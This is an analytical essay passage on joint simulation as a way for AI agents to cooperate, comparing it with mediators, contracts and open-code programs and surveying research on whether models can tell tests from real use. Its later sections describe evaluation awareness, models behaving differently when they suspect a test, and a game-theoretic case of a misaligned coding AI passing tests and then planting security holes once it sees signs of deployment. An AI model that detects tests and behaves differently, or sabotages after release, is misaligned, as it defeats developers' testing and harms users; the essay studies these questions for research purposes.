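In the donation example, Cecile carries out the agents' decisions, so she needs authority over Alice's and Bob's money. With that authority, she could enforce an agreement that either both give $50,000 or neither gives anything. She would not need to copy the agents, make random draws or keep the simulation depth secret. Kovarik and colleagues themselves note that various methods can solve the donors' problem, and they cite two papers on exactly this case.

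The operator could instead only show the agents the record and let them act for themselves, as in the harder version with the online bank accounts. Kovarik and colleagues find it plausible that disguising reality becomes much harder as the agent has more contact with the world. If the sceptics are right, joint simulation is needed only in harder cases like this one, where it may be infeasible.

Defenders of joint simulation can answer that the alternatives require more from the principals, who would have to agree on terms, perhaps explain what they want and why, and give someone the power to act for them or punish them. The strength of this answer depends on how the alternatives work.

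### Mediators

A mediator moves for the players who delegate to it, following a rule published in advance. Players can still choose to move for themselves. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of navigation systems, which could coordinate the routes of the drivers who follow them.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a suitable rule is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. With the payoffs used so far, an agent gets the following:

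| The agent's choice | If the other delegates | If the other defects | If the other cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If both agents delegate, each gets 2, and an agent that withdraws drops to 1 or 0, so mutual delegation is an equilibrium. Delegating is also never worse than defecting, whatever the other agent does.

An agent that tries to start cooperation in a joint simulation takes a small risk. At a simulation probability (p) of 0.9, one encounter in ten has no simulations. The agent then cooperates without having seen anything, and gets 0 instead of 1 if the other agent defects.

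A mediator also has much lighter duties than a joint-simulation operator. It has to follow its published rule and be able to make the moves, but it doesn't need to copy the agents, read their code or hide anything from them.

### Contracts

A contract changes the agents' payoffs but leaves them free to choose their moves. Suppose the agents agree that whoever defects pays the other 1.5 points. An agent that betrays a cooperator then gets 1.5 instead of 3, and the cooperator gets 1.5 instead of 0. If both defect, the payments cancel and each gets 1. Each agent now does better by cooperating, whether the other cooperates (2 instead of 1.5) or defects (1.5 instead of 1). Any payment above 1 point has this effect.

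Contracts can also enable deals that joint simulation can't. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, one player can either take 1 point for itself or take nothing and let the other player earn 10. Joint simulation gives the first player no reason to help, because no combination of moves gives it more than the 1 point it can always secure alone. If a contract commits the second player to give the first 5 points in return for helping, each ends up with 5.

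A contract works only if someone can observe the real moves and make the defector pay, and if the players have something of value that they can transfer. Tewolde and colleagues point out that the second condition often fails, for instance when an object means more to its owner than to anyone else. They also cite a 2005 result that unilateral promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Later designs therefore have the players accept a contract before it takes effect, or build up the payments in steps.

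### Do the principals have to agree on terms?

In joint simulation, the principals, Alice and Bob, each write a program and don't have to draft or sign terms on how much the other should give. But programs written separately may be incompatible. If Alice's program requires $50,000 from each side and Bob's requires $40,000, both programs detect a breach in the first simulation and give nothing from then on.

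More flexible programs could find terms by themselves. Suppose Alice's program starts at $50,000 and Bob's at $40,000, and each then gives the lower of the two amounts from the simulation one level down. The most deeply nested copies give their starting amounts, and both programs give $40,000 at every level above. Alice actually gives more than Bob only if no simulations are run.

This saves little when the terms are simple numbers, because language models can already agree on such terms. In the experiment by Tewolde and colleagues, the models proposed mediators and contracts to each other and voted on them. In most games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70% to 90% of the time.

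Joint simulation has a larger advantage over contracts when cooperation is hard to define in advance. Two firms whose agents share a warehouse may want the agents to be considerate of each other at busy times, but no contract can list everything this involves. In a joint simulation, each agent could watch how the other behaves and judge whether that is good enough. But the operator would have to simulate a busy warehouse convincingly, so this advantage matters most in situations that are difficult to simulate.

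In a joint simulation, the principals also don't have to explain their reasons. This is an advantage over showing each other their code, but hardly over a contract, which doesn't include motives either. A joint simulation may even reveal more than a contract does. At p = 0.99, each side sees an average of 99 simulated moves by the other, which could show how much the other is willing to concede.

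### Keeping the power to act

The defenders' reply is strongest when the operator only provides information. A mediator must be able to act for the parties, and whoever enforces a contract must be able to penalize the side that breaks it. Two governments whose patrol ships share a strait would probably not let an outsider steer the ships, and no court could reliably make either government pay. An operator that only shows the governments' agents a record needs neither power.

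Kovarik and colleagues point out that simpler signals, such as traffic lights, can't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as recursive joint simulation can. A traffic light works without controlling anyone's car because each driver does best to obey it if the others do, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma an agent gains by defecting whatever the signal.

This reply covers fewer cases than it seems to. Principals can delegate narrowly, as Alice and Bob do when they let Cecile pay up to $100,000 to one charity. They can also leave deposits with a bank, which gives the bank some leverage over them without control of their actions, provided it can tell whether they kept their word. These alternatives to joint simulation are unavailable only if the principals refuse to delegate even a limited move and nobody can verify or punish a breach. In those cases the agents usually act for themselves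 in complicated surroundings, so the success of joint simulation depends on whether the operator can disguise reality.

### Programs that read or run each other

Open code needs neither an enforcer nor an operator to run the simulations. Each principal submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses a move. The programs form a program equilibrium if neither principal could gain by submitting a different program.

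One cooperative program for the Prisoner's Dilemma compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if they are identical and otherwise defects. If both principals submit this program, each gets 2. If only one does, the program defects and the other principal gets at most 1. Cooper and colleagues recount that Moshe Tennenholtz used comparisons of this kind in 2004 to prove a folk theorem for program equilibrium, which covers about the same range of outcomes as the folk theorem for repeated games.

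The comparison is fragile, though, because two programs that behave identically but differ in one variable name would defect against each other. The principals would have to agree on the exact text of a program, which is at least as hard as agreeing on a contract.

A more tolerant program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. But it may be impossible to prove this about a large neural network, so the approach doesn't suit language models.

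In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld, who later worked on joint simulation, proposed a program that only has to run the other player's program. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and makes the same move. If two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates without running another simulation. Each program above it in the chain then makes the same move, so both players' programs cooperate.

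A program that always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 2ε. Cooperating gets 2, so always defecting does no better if ε is at most 1/2. Joint simulation has the same condition, with ε as the probability of stopping (1 − p).

Cooper and colleagues show that Oesterheld's program may run forever in games with more than two players. In a three-player game, it would have to simulate two others, each of which might simulate two more. If ε is 0.1, the simulations end at most one time in nine. Cooper and colleagues' improved program first draws the number of earlier rounds it will simulate. It then gives each simulated program a shortened version of its own random numbers, which makes that program simulate fewer rounds, so the process always ends.

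Random behaviour causes another problem, as one of their examples illustrates. A sender has $3 to keep or pass on. If passed on, the money doubles to $6, and the recipient either keeps it all (greedy) or returns $4 (fair). Suppose the sender runs the recipient's program once and passes on the money if the program was fair. A recipient that is greedy a quarter of the time gets the money three-quarters of the time and keeps $3 of it on average. Its overall average is therefore $2.25, compared with $2 for a recipient that is always fair. If the sender runs the program twice and requires fairness both times, being greedy some of the time no longer earns the recipient more than always being fair.

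Extra runs don't solve every case. The three pirates from the earlier example still need a common source of random numbers to keep cooperating all the time. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any programs that learn about each other only by running each other need one. But publishing random numbers is much easier than running a joint simulation, so principals who are willing to show each other their programs need much less help from a third party.

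Many principals will not be willing to show each other their agents' code. If the agent is a language model, its program includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its instructions, and few companies would hand these to a rival. In a joint simulation, each principal gives its code only to the operator. With either open code or joint simulation, though, the principals need assurance that the program submitted is the one that will act.

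### When the conflict comes from a secret

Some conflicts arise because one side has information that it can't safely reveal. Joint simulation lets the principals keep their reasons to themselves, which is no advantage in these conflicts. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that can reveal a secret on condition that the other side has committed not to misuse it.

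In one example, two countries are close to war over a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war would cost each side 0.1. Country 2 would win 70% of the time if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak. A strong country 2 therefore expects 0.6 from war and would accept no smaller share in a settlement, while a weak one expects 0.2 and would accept a share that small.

Country 1 has to make an offer without knowing whether it faces a strong or a weak army. Offering 0.6 guarantees peace and leaves Country 1 with 0.4. Offering 0.2 leaves it with 0.8 if the army is weak, but leads to a war worth only 0.2 to it if the army is strong. Country 1 does better on average with the low offer whenever it thinks the chance of a strong army is below two-thirds.

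A strong country 2 could avoid the war by admitting inspectors. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could then attack. Country 2 would get its 0.6 minus the damage from the attack, which is worse than going to war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side submits a commitment device, which could be a program. Country 2's device admits the inspectors only if country 1's device accepts an agreed division and rules out the attack. If country 1 submits any other device, it learns nothing and country 2 punishes it. With these devices, the two countries could share the 0.2 that war would destroy, giving country 2 0.7 and country 1 0.3.

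A folk theorem for such devices covers every feasible outcome, including efficient ones, that gives each player at least as much as it could get if the others punished it while keeping their secrets. The players don't need a mediator to reach these outcomes.

The theorem assumes that nobody can disclose false information or escape a commitment. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that current systems cannot guarantee this, and they present the result as an upper limit on what advanced agents could achieve. They also describe how to build the disclosure devices from programs that simulate each other, based on Oesterheld's. Simulation could therefore be part of conditional disclosure rather than an alternative to it.

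### What language models do with these mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues tested other mechanisms on the same six models that played their repeated games. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in all. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, they played a pricing game in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other, a game of trust, and a three-player game about contributing to a common good. For mediation and contracts, the models played under the proposal that had won the vote, but they could still choose not to delegate to the mediator or reject the contract.

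The table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the result after better-scoring models gradually displaced the others in a simulated population.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the histories of past partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, own history only | 0.32 | not calculated |
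| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The left-hand column weakly supports the sceptics. The margins of error are 0.14 for repetition, 0.08 for mediation and 0.04 for contracts, so mediation's lead over repetition is uncertain. The differences almost disappear after selection, which suggests that weaker models caused much of the gap. Under mediation, for instance, GPT-4o scored 0.24, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.85. GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to the mediator that had won the vote.

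The models were fairly good at designing the mechanisms. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, delegating was an equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the mediators they proposed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did. In the trust game, only 50% to 67% of most models' contracts did so.

Contracts sometimes divided the gains unevenly. The non-reasoning version of Gemini averaged 1.14, more than its share from full cooperation, because other players paid it. Claude averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues remark that it was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

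The experiments did not test joint simulation, and repeated games are only indirect evidence about it. The models earned points in every round, never had to consider that they might be copies, and could recover from a bad start. In the pricing and common-good games, three of the six models often defected in the first round even though they would probably meet the same partners again. In a joint simulation, the deepest copies make the corresponding moves, and under grim trigger a single defection there leads to defection in every later play, including the real one.

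The experiment also doesn't show whether models would respond to the simulation probability. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues set the chance of another round to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and cooperation differed little between the three. But all three values are above the threshold of 1/2, so even a perfectly rational agent could have cooperated at each.

Kovarik and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical. A simple test would add joint simulation to the same set of games. The experimenters would explain the procedure to each model, show it the record from the levels below, and count only the real moves. To test whether the models understand the incentives, they could set p below and above 1/2 and see whether cooperation begins at about that value.

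### Can language models read each other's code?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code. All the models were less accurate on strategies that use random numbers.

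Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. But Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner obtained the correct answers by running the strategies, just as a joint simulation runs the agents. Watching an agent run is more reliable than having a model read its code, at least in the situations the run covers.

In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Each match had ten rounds, after which the agents could study their opponent's program and rewrite their own. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

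The deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents. In a simulated population playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated game where agents collect coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their score displaced both types.

This is weak evidence for program equilibrium in a single encounter. The agents met repeatedly, so they could also cooperate by responding to each other's past behaviour. They seem to have done so, since their programs examined the opponent's code much less after the first match.

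### Cooperating on a similarity score

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave models much less information. They told each of nine models that its similarity to the other player was a figure between 0% and 100%, then had it play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and they reached full cooperation at a stated similarity somewhere between 60% and 80%.

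Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its runs at a score of 80% but stopped cooperating at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

Kundu and colleagues also offer a theory of this behaviour. Suppose both agents are inclined to cooperate, and one considers defecting. If b is the probability that the other would make the same change, defecting yields b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b with the payoffs used here. This is the formula for joint simulation with b in place of p, so cooperation again holds when b is at least 1/2.

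The formulas match, but only the similarity formula relies on the disputed idea that an agent's own choice is evidence of what the other will choose. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a decision-maker its own choice could not influence, so it defected even at 100% similarity.

Similarity scores ranked among the top three when compared with the mechanisms in the earlier experiment. An institution could also calculate them easily from ordinary tests, without bringing the agents together. But the models relied on them too readily. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores based on random noise, and three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models judged similarity themselves from another model's written reasoning, they consistently rated it high.

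Anyone who could supply a false score could exploit such models. Even an accurate score describes only an agent's past answers, not its instructions for the coming encounter. A rival's agent could give the same answers as another agent on every test and still have instructions to defect this time. A joint simulation could expose those instructions if the operator's copy of the agent included them and could not tell it was being simulated.

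## Whether agents can be kept from telling simulation from reality

Joint simulation depends on agents being unable to tell whether they are in a simulation. Kovarik and colleagues consider two objections. One is that no simulation could pass for reality, even in principle. The other is that, in practice, nobody will manage to build one good enough to fool a capable agent.

### Could an agent always know that it is real?

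The objection in principle can start from consciousness. If a simulated mind is never conscious, and a conscious agent knows it is conscious, then such an agent could work out that it is real by examining its own experience.

Kovarik and colleagues leave open whether this argument works for humans but say it doesn't apply to AI agents. The real agent is already a program on a computer, and its copy may run on the same computer. Everything the agent learns about its surroundings reaches it as a stream of bits. If the operator supplies the same bits in a simulation, the agent cannot tell it from reality.

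The agent's doubt also differs from the question of whether humans live in a simulation. People who found out that they did would have to revise their whole picture of the world. An agent in a joint simulation can already have the right picture, including who runs the copies and why, and be unsure only of which copy it is.

Even if a conscious, human-level AI could always tell simulation from reality, this would rule out joint simulation only for that kind of AI. Developers routinely test simpler programs that can't distinguish a test from real use, and a designer could write the reasoning "I may be a copy" into such a program by hand. Kovarik and colleagues therefore ask whether, for a given task, there is an agent advanced enough to do it but simple enough to be fooled by a simulation of it.

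### Cecile's programs and the bank accounts

The practical objection is that a capable agent could run an experiment chosen at random, and the operator can't prepare for every experiment. Kovarik and colleagues take this objection seriously. They suspect that the difficulty of fooling an agent depends less on its complexity than on how much it interacts with its surroundings and how actively it tries to find out whether it is in a simulation.

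Cecile has nothing to imitate in the original donation example, because a list of numbers is each program's entire world. If the agents have to pay from their owners' online accounts, she needs a copy of the bank with a login page, a balance, years of past transactions and realistic delays. The copy also has to respond correctly to whatever the agent does. If the agent moves $50,000 out of savings, the money must appear in the other account a moment later. Some things only the bank can produce, such as a security code sent to the owner's phone, and the agent needs to find only one difference to tell that it is in a simulation.

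### How strong a clue cooperation can survive

A higher simulation probability (p) can make up for some differences between simulation and reality. The number of plays this takes can be calculated from the model's payoffs, though Kovarik and colleagues don't calculate it.

Suppose Cecile's copy of the bank's website contains a visible mistake in nine simulations out of ten. A page without mistakes is then ten times as likely in reality as in a simulation. Call this ratio L. Before the agent sees the page, the odds that it is real are (1 − p) to p. A flawless page multiplies those odds by L:

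odds of being real = L × (1 − p) / p

With the payoffs used so far, cooperation holds as long as these odds don't exceed 1, so p must be at least L/(L + 1). At that minimum, an encounter takes L + 1 plays on average, including the real one. For L = 10, the minimum is 10/11, or about 0.91, and the average is 11 plays.

Independent clues multiply, so a few weak ones soon amount to a strong one.

| Independent clues, each twice as common in reality | Combined L | Smallest p | Average plays |
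|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.667 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.889 | 9 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.970 | 33 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.999 | 1,025 |

A larger reward for betrayal increases the number of plays needed further. If betraying a cooperator yielded 11 instead of 3, a clue with L = 10 would require an average of 91 plays instead of 11.

The calculation assumes that copies that see a flawless page still cooperate. If they defected, one simulated level in ten would contain a defection. At p = 0.9, about 47% of encounters would then contain a defection before the real agents had moved, and agents following grim trigger would defect in reality as well. Copies that see a mistake are less of a problem. They know they are copies, so they know that defecting gains their principals nothing and may lose them the other side's cooperation.

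### Clues that occur only in reality

Running more simulations doesn't help against a clue that appears only in real encounters, so the damage depends on how often agents notice one. Suppose each agent independently notices such a clue in a fraction q of real encounters, and defects when it does. With the same payoffs, each principal expects 2 − q on average. If q is 5%, that is 1.95, compared with 1 without joint simulation. Agents that see no clue still have reason to cooperate when p is at least 1/2.

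If only one agent can spot the clue, its principal gains more than the other. Suppose Alice's agent notices it in 30% of real encounters and Bob's never does. Alice then expects 2.3 and Bob 1.4, though Bob still gains from taking part if p is at least about 0.71. Each principal would therefore like an agent that is better than the other's at recognising reality, and the operator can't count on either of them to submit one that doesn't look for clues.

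A similar problem arises when a company tests its own AI before release. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses it as a game between the company and the AI. In the paper's example, the company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never writes insecure code. Users then give it 10,000 tasks. The AI has a 50% chance of being misaligned. A misaligned AI wants only to plant security holes after release, so behaving well after release and not being released are equally worthless to it.

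Suppose a misaligned AI sabotages 1% of all tasks out of fixed habit. It would almost certainly fail at least one of 1,000 tests, so an AI that passes all of them has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being misaligned. But a misaligned AI that plans ahead and always recognises a test would behave perfectly in all 1,000 and then do as it liked.

An AI that plans ahead but can never recognise a test has to choose a single rate of sabotage for both tests and real tasks. Its best choice is about 1 in 1,000, which gives it a 37% chance of passing the tests. If it passes, it plants about ten security holes. Even when the tests don't catch it, the risk of failing them limits how much harm it does. But by the same numbers, an AI that has passed still has a 27% chance of being misaligned.

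The outcome changes if some real tasks contain an unmistakable sign that the AI is in use, and no test does. The AI can then behave perfectly until it sees the sign. In this example, waiting for the sign becomes its best policy once the sign appears in about one real task in 1,000. If the sign appears in 1% of real tasks, the AI passes every test, however many are run, and plants about 100 security holes.

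When the tests contain the telltale signs instead, the AI assumes that a task without them is probably real and may sabotage it. Some tasks without the signs are also tests, so the company can still catch the AI.

Kovařík and colleagues warn against using such a simple model to estimate real-world numbers. But the asymmetry also applies to joint simulation, so an operator should look for features of reality that its simulations lack before correcting the simulations' visible flaws.

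### How often current models recognise a test

Nobody appears to have measured how well agents can detect a joint simulation, so the closest evidence comes from safety tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used. Developers measure it because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with customers.

In Anthropic's automated audits, a judge model found that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and that this influenced a concrete choice, in 43% of transcripts. This is the highest rate among the company's recent models, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and the judge model scored it from 1 to 10. The rates count scores of 6 or more. *Anthropic should measure the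 effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures from the model's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, and criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November 2026 study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Across six models, the reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

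These rates allow a rough estimate of L. A transcript in which the model voices no suspicion is 1.8 to 5.9 times as common in real use as in the test. If that were the only clue, an average of seven plays would be enough to offset it.

However, a model may be aware that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model voiced this awareness in about 1% of its turns in the audits. In another 6.5%, its internal activity suggested awareness that it didn't voice, and a further 9.4% were unclear. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5, from June 2026, had significant awareness that it didn't always voice, and that Sonnet 5, from the same month, voiced awareness significantly more than earlier models did.

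A model may recognise a test without saying so, and asking it directly avoids this problem. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project of the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, showed 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Each model answered up to five questions per transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to serve a real need. Its score was the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

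The scores can be roughly converted to values of L by assuming that the models' evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for tests and one for real use. At a score of 0.76, one real conversation in 20 would contain evidence with L above about 8.5. At 0.89, that threshold would be 78. Sustaining cooperation in 95% of real encounters would then take an average of about ten plays for the weakest models and about 80 for the strongest.

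That could be too pessimistic for joint simulation. The tests and the real conversations in the study differed in subject as well as setting, since many tests were short questions and much of the real use was long coding sessions. A joint simulation repeats the same task at every level. It also does no harm if an agent suspects it is a copy, since it should expect to be one. Only a visible difference between simulation and reality can undermine cooperation. But an agent with a large sum at stake has more reason to search for differences than a model answering questions about a transcript.

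Earlier studies found the same ability in weaker models. Li and colleagues report that in 2024 Claude 3 Opus wrote during a test that someone might have inserted an odd sentence to see if it was paying attention. In 2025, Apollo Research found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in some tests. The same year, Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.83 on 1,000 transcripts, and up to 0.95 on those where models used tools to carry out tasks.

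### What models do when they notice

Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. In another, recognising a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities. Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects" for Opus 4.8 in May 2026.

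One newer model may react more strongly to being told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often two of Anthropic's models took a forbidden shortcut on a task designed to tempt them into it. When the models were told in the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

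All six of Hsu and Arnesen's models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. According to Infobae, their behaviour depended on what they thought the test was for. Those that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings respected them 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought they had to resist malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately.

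An agent that behaves differently when it believes it is a copy would damage a joint simulation, whether it behaves better or worse. If it behaves better, it builds a cooperative record and then betrays the other side in reality. If it behaves worse, perhaps because it thinks a simulation has no consequences, the record includes defections that the real agent would never have committed.

### Dr Evil and the copy's motives

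Joint simulation also needs copies that care only about the real outcome. A well-known thought experiment from a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga relies on self-interest instead. Dr Evil is safe in a base on the moon and plans to destroy the Earth. His enemies tell him they have created an exact duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and will torture the duplicate if it doesn't surrender. Dr Evil can't tell whether he is the original or the duplicate, so he has reason to surrender to avoid being tortured.

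Kovarik and colleagues point out that this threat does not work on an agent that cares only about the real world, even when the agent is in a simulation.

Caring about one's own fate as a duplicate leads to surrender in Elga's case, but a similar concern undermines cooperation in a joint simulation. Suppose a copy values points in its own simulated game at a fraction w of real points. An agent then gains something by defecting even if it is a copy, and the smallest p that sustains cooperation rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − w). If w is 0.5, p must be at least 2/3. If simulated points count as much as real ones, no p is high enough.

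Principals would therefore need to word their instructions carefully. A language model told to maximise its points may take this to mean points in the game it is currently playing. The operator could have each principal state in its instructions that only the real outcome counts, and could test beforehand whether the agents follow that instruction.

### How far developers have got with realistic tests

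Developers have tried to make their tests harder to recognise. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic found Opus 4.8 voiced more awareness of being tested than its recent predecessors did, although one of the company's automated audits gave the opposite result. Anthropic also used test environments that it believed the model could not distinguish from real use. That belief is hard to check from outside, since a model can recognise a test without saying so.

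Another method starts from real conversations. A tester removes the last reply from an anonymised conversation and has the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that this didn't remove traces of the model from the original conversation, even when they replaced the last nine messages. The identity of the original model still accounted for between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed.

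Using real conversations is even harder when the model can use tools, because someone has to invent the tools' replies. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that inconsistencies in those replies can reveal the simulation even if the conversation is genuine. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) adds that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

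Anthropic has also tried suppressing a model's internal signs of awareness that it is being tested, instead of improving the test. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that this made the model voice such awareness less often but had much less effect on awareness it didn't voice. Some forms of misbehaviour, such as cooperation with harmful instructions, became modestly more common, while most other results changed little. An operator could use this method only if it made the same change to the real agents, because otherwise the simulated agents would no longer be true copies.

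Some tests may be impossible to disguise because the situation they simulate is suspicious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many dangerous behaviours can occur only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to AI. A model given such a task has good reason to suspect a test. This is less of a problem for joint simulation, because the principals really are about to give the agent the task, and the real task will look just as strange as the simulated one.

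The developers' experience therefore suggests that an operator can't keep using one convincing environment without testing it again with every new generation of agents, though it doesn't show that joint simulation is impossible. Kovařík and colleagues consider it an open question whether more capable AI will help more with building realistic simulations or with detecting them.

### Making reality resemble the simulation

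An operator can also reduce what the real agent sees until a simulation can match it. Kovařík and colleagues mention this option for ordinary testing, where a company could limit the inputs its AI receives after release to those its tests cover.

For the two governments whose patrol ships share a strait, a simulation that had to imitate radar screens, radio traffic and the weather would contain many small errors. Instead, each agent could receive a short form giving the two ships' positions and speeds, rounded to agreed units, and return a heading. The operator would then have to imitate only a few numbers. In a real encounter, each government's own crew could fill in the form and steer the ship, so neither side would have to let an outsider act for it.

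A narrow form avoids part of the dilemma from the previous section, because it makes the simulation easy without giving the operator the power to carry out the moves.

Showing the agent only the form has two disadvantages. The agent can't respond to anything the form leaves out, such as a fishing boat in its path. And if a government secretly lets its real agent see more than the form, that agent will know it isn't in a simulation.

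For tasks with richer inputs, the operator can record reality once and show the same recording at every level. In the harder version of the donation example, Cecile could save each owner's balance and recent transactions before the first simulation. All the copies and the real agents would receive the same file, and none would log in to the bank. However, the recording becomes outdated while the simulations run. If each play takes a minute and p is 0.99, the file is on average more than an hour and a half old when the real agents choose. A delay that long hardly matters for a donation but makes the method unsuitable for most trading.

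A recording also contains no response to an offer or transfer that nobody made at the time. Once the agent's actions affect what it sees next, the operator has to simulate the response, and the risk of inconsistencies returns. Recorded inputs are therefore suitable for a single decision based on fixed information, but not for a negotiation with the outside world.

The principals could also choose simpler agents, but a smaller language model is probably not simple enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and found an internal distinction between tests and real use in all of them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 37 open models and attributes the ability mainly to training in following instructions, and less to size. Almost any model that could serve as a negotiator has had that training.

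A short program is a safer choice because it processes only the inputs its author planned for and lacks the general knowledge to judge whether a bank's website looks right. A strong language model could write the program in advance.

### Proving that an agent cannot tell

Rival principals will want more than the operator's opinion that the simulation is good enough. Kovarik and colleagues call for agents and procedures that can verifiably show that the agents won't notice any difference between simulation and reality.

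The best demonstration would be for the principals to show that the agent receives only certain listed inputs, and that those inputs are produced in the same way at every level. Even the most capable agent would then have no evidence of which level it is on. For Cecile's programs, this means checking the code that runs them and making sure they have no access to a clock, a network or leftover files. For the patrol ships, the governments would also have to check how the crews fill in the forms.

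When the inputs can't be identical, the principals have to rely on experiments. For example, they could show the agent a mixture of real and simulated episodes and ask it to sort them. If it does no better than chance, this is some evidence that it can't tell them apart. But the agent could fail on purpose if it or its principal wants to keep an advantage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes honest answers and that nobody has tested this assumption.

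It would be more reliable to let each principal train the best detector it can on the inputs that its rival's agent will receive. Each has good reason to look for clues, since the rival's agent could use them against its own. If neither detector beats chance, the inputs probably contain little that a similar agent could use. If a detector does find a clue, the principals can estimate L and raise p accordingly.

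The number of real episodes limits how much such an experiment can prove. If 300 real episodes contain no unmistakable sign of reality, the principals can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of real encounters contain one. By the earlier calculation, a principal whose agent never notices such signs would then expect at least 1.98 instead of 2. Two trading firms could easily collect 300 episodes, but two governments preparing for a single crisis would have none, so they would have to restrict the inputs until they could prove them identical in simulation and reality.

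## Whether the agent simulated is the agent that acts

Even if agents can't tell a simulation from reality, its results are not evidence of what will happen in the real encounter if a different agent acts there. Suppose two fishing companies share a stock, and each has an agent that sets its fleet's catch for the season. The payoffs are the same as before, now as profits in millions of dollars. Each company earns 2 if both fish lightly and 1 if both fish heavily. If only one fishes heavily, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. Company A gives the operator an agent that fishes lightly as long as the record is clean. Every simulation ends well, so company B's real agent orders a small catch. Company A then takes its orders from a second agent, which the operator never saw, and fishes heavily.

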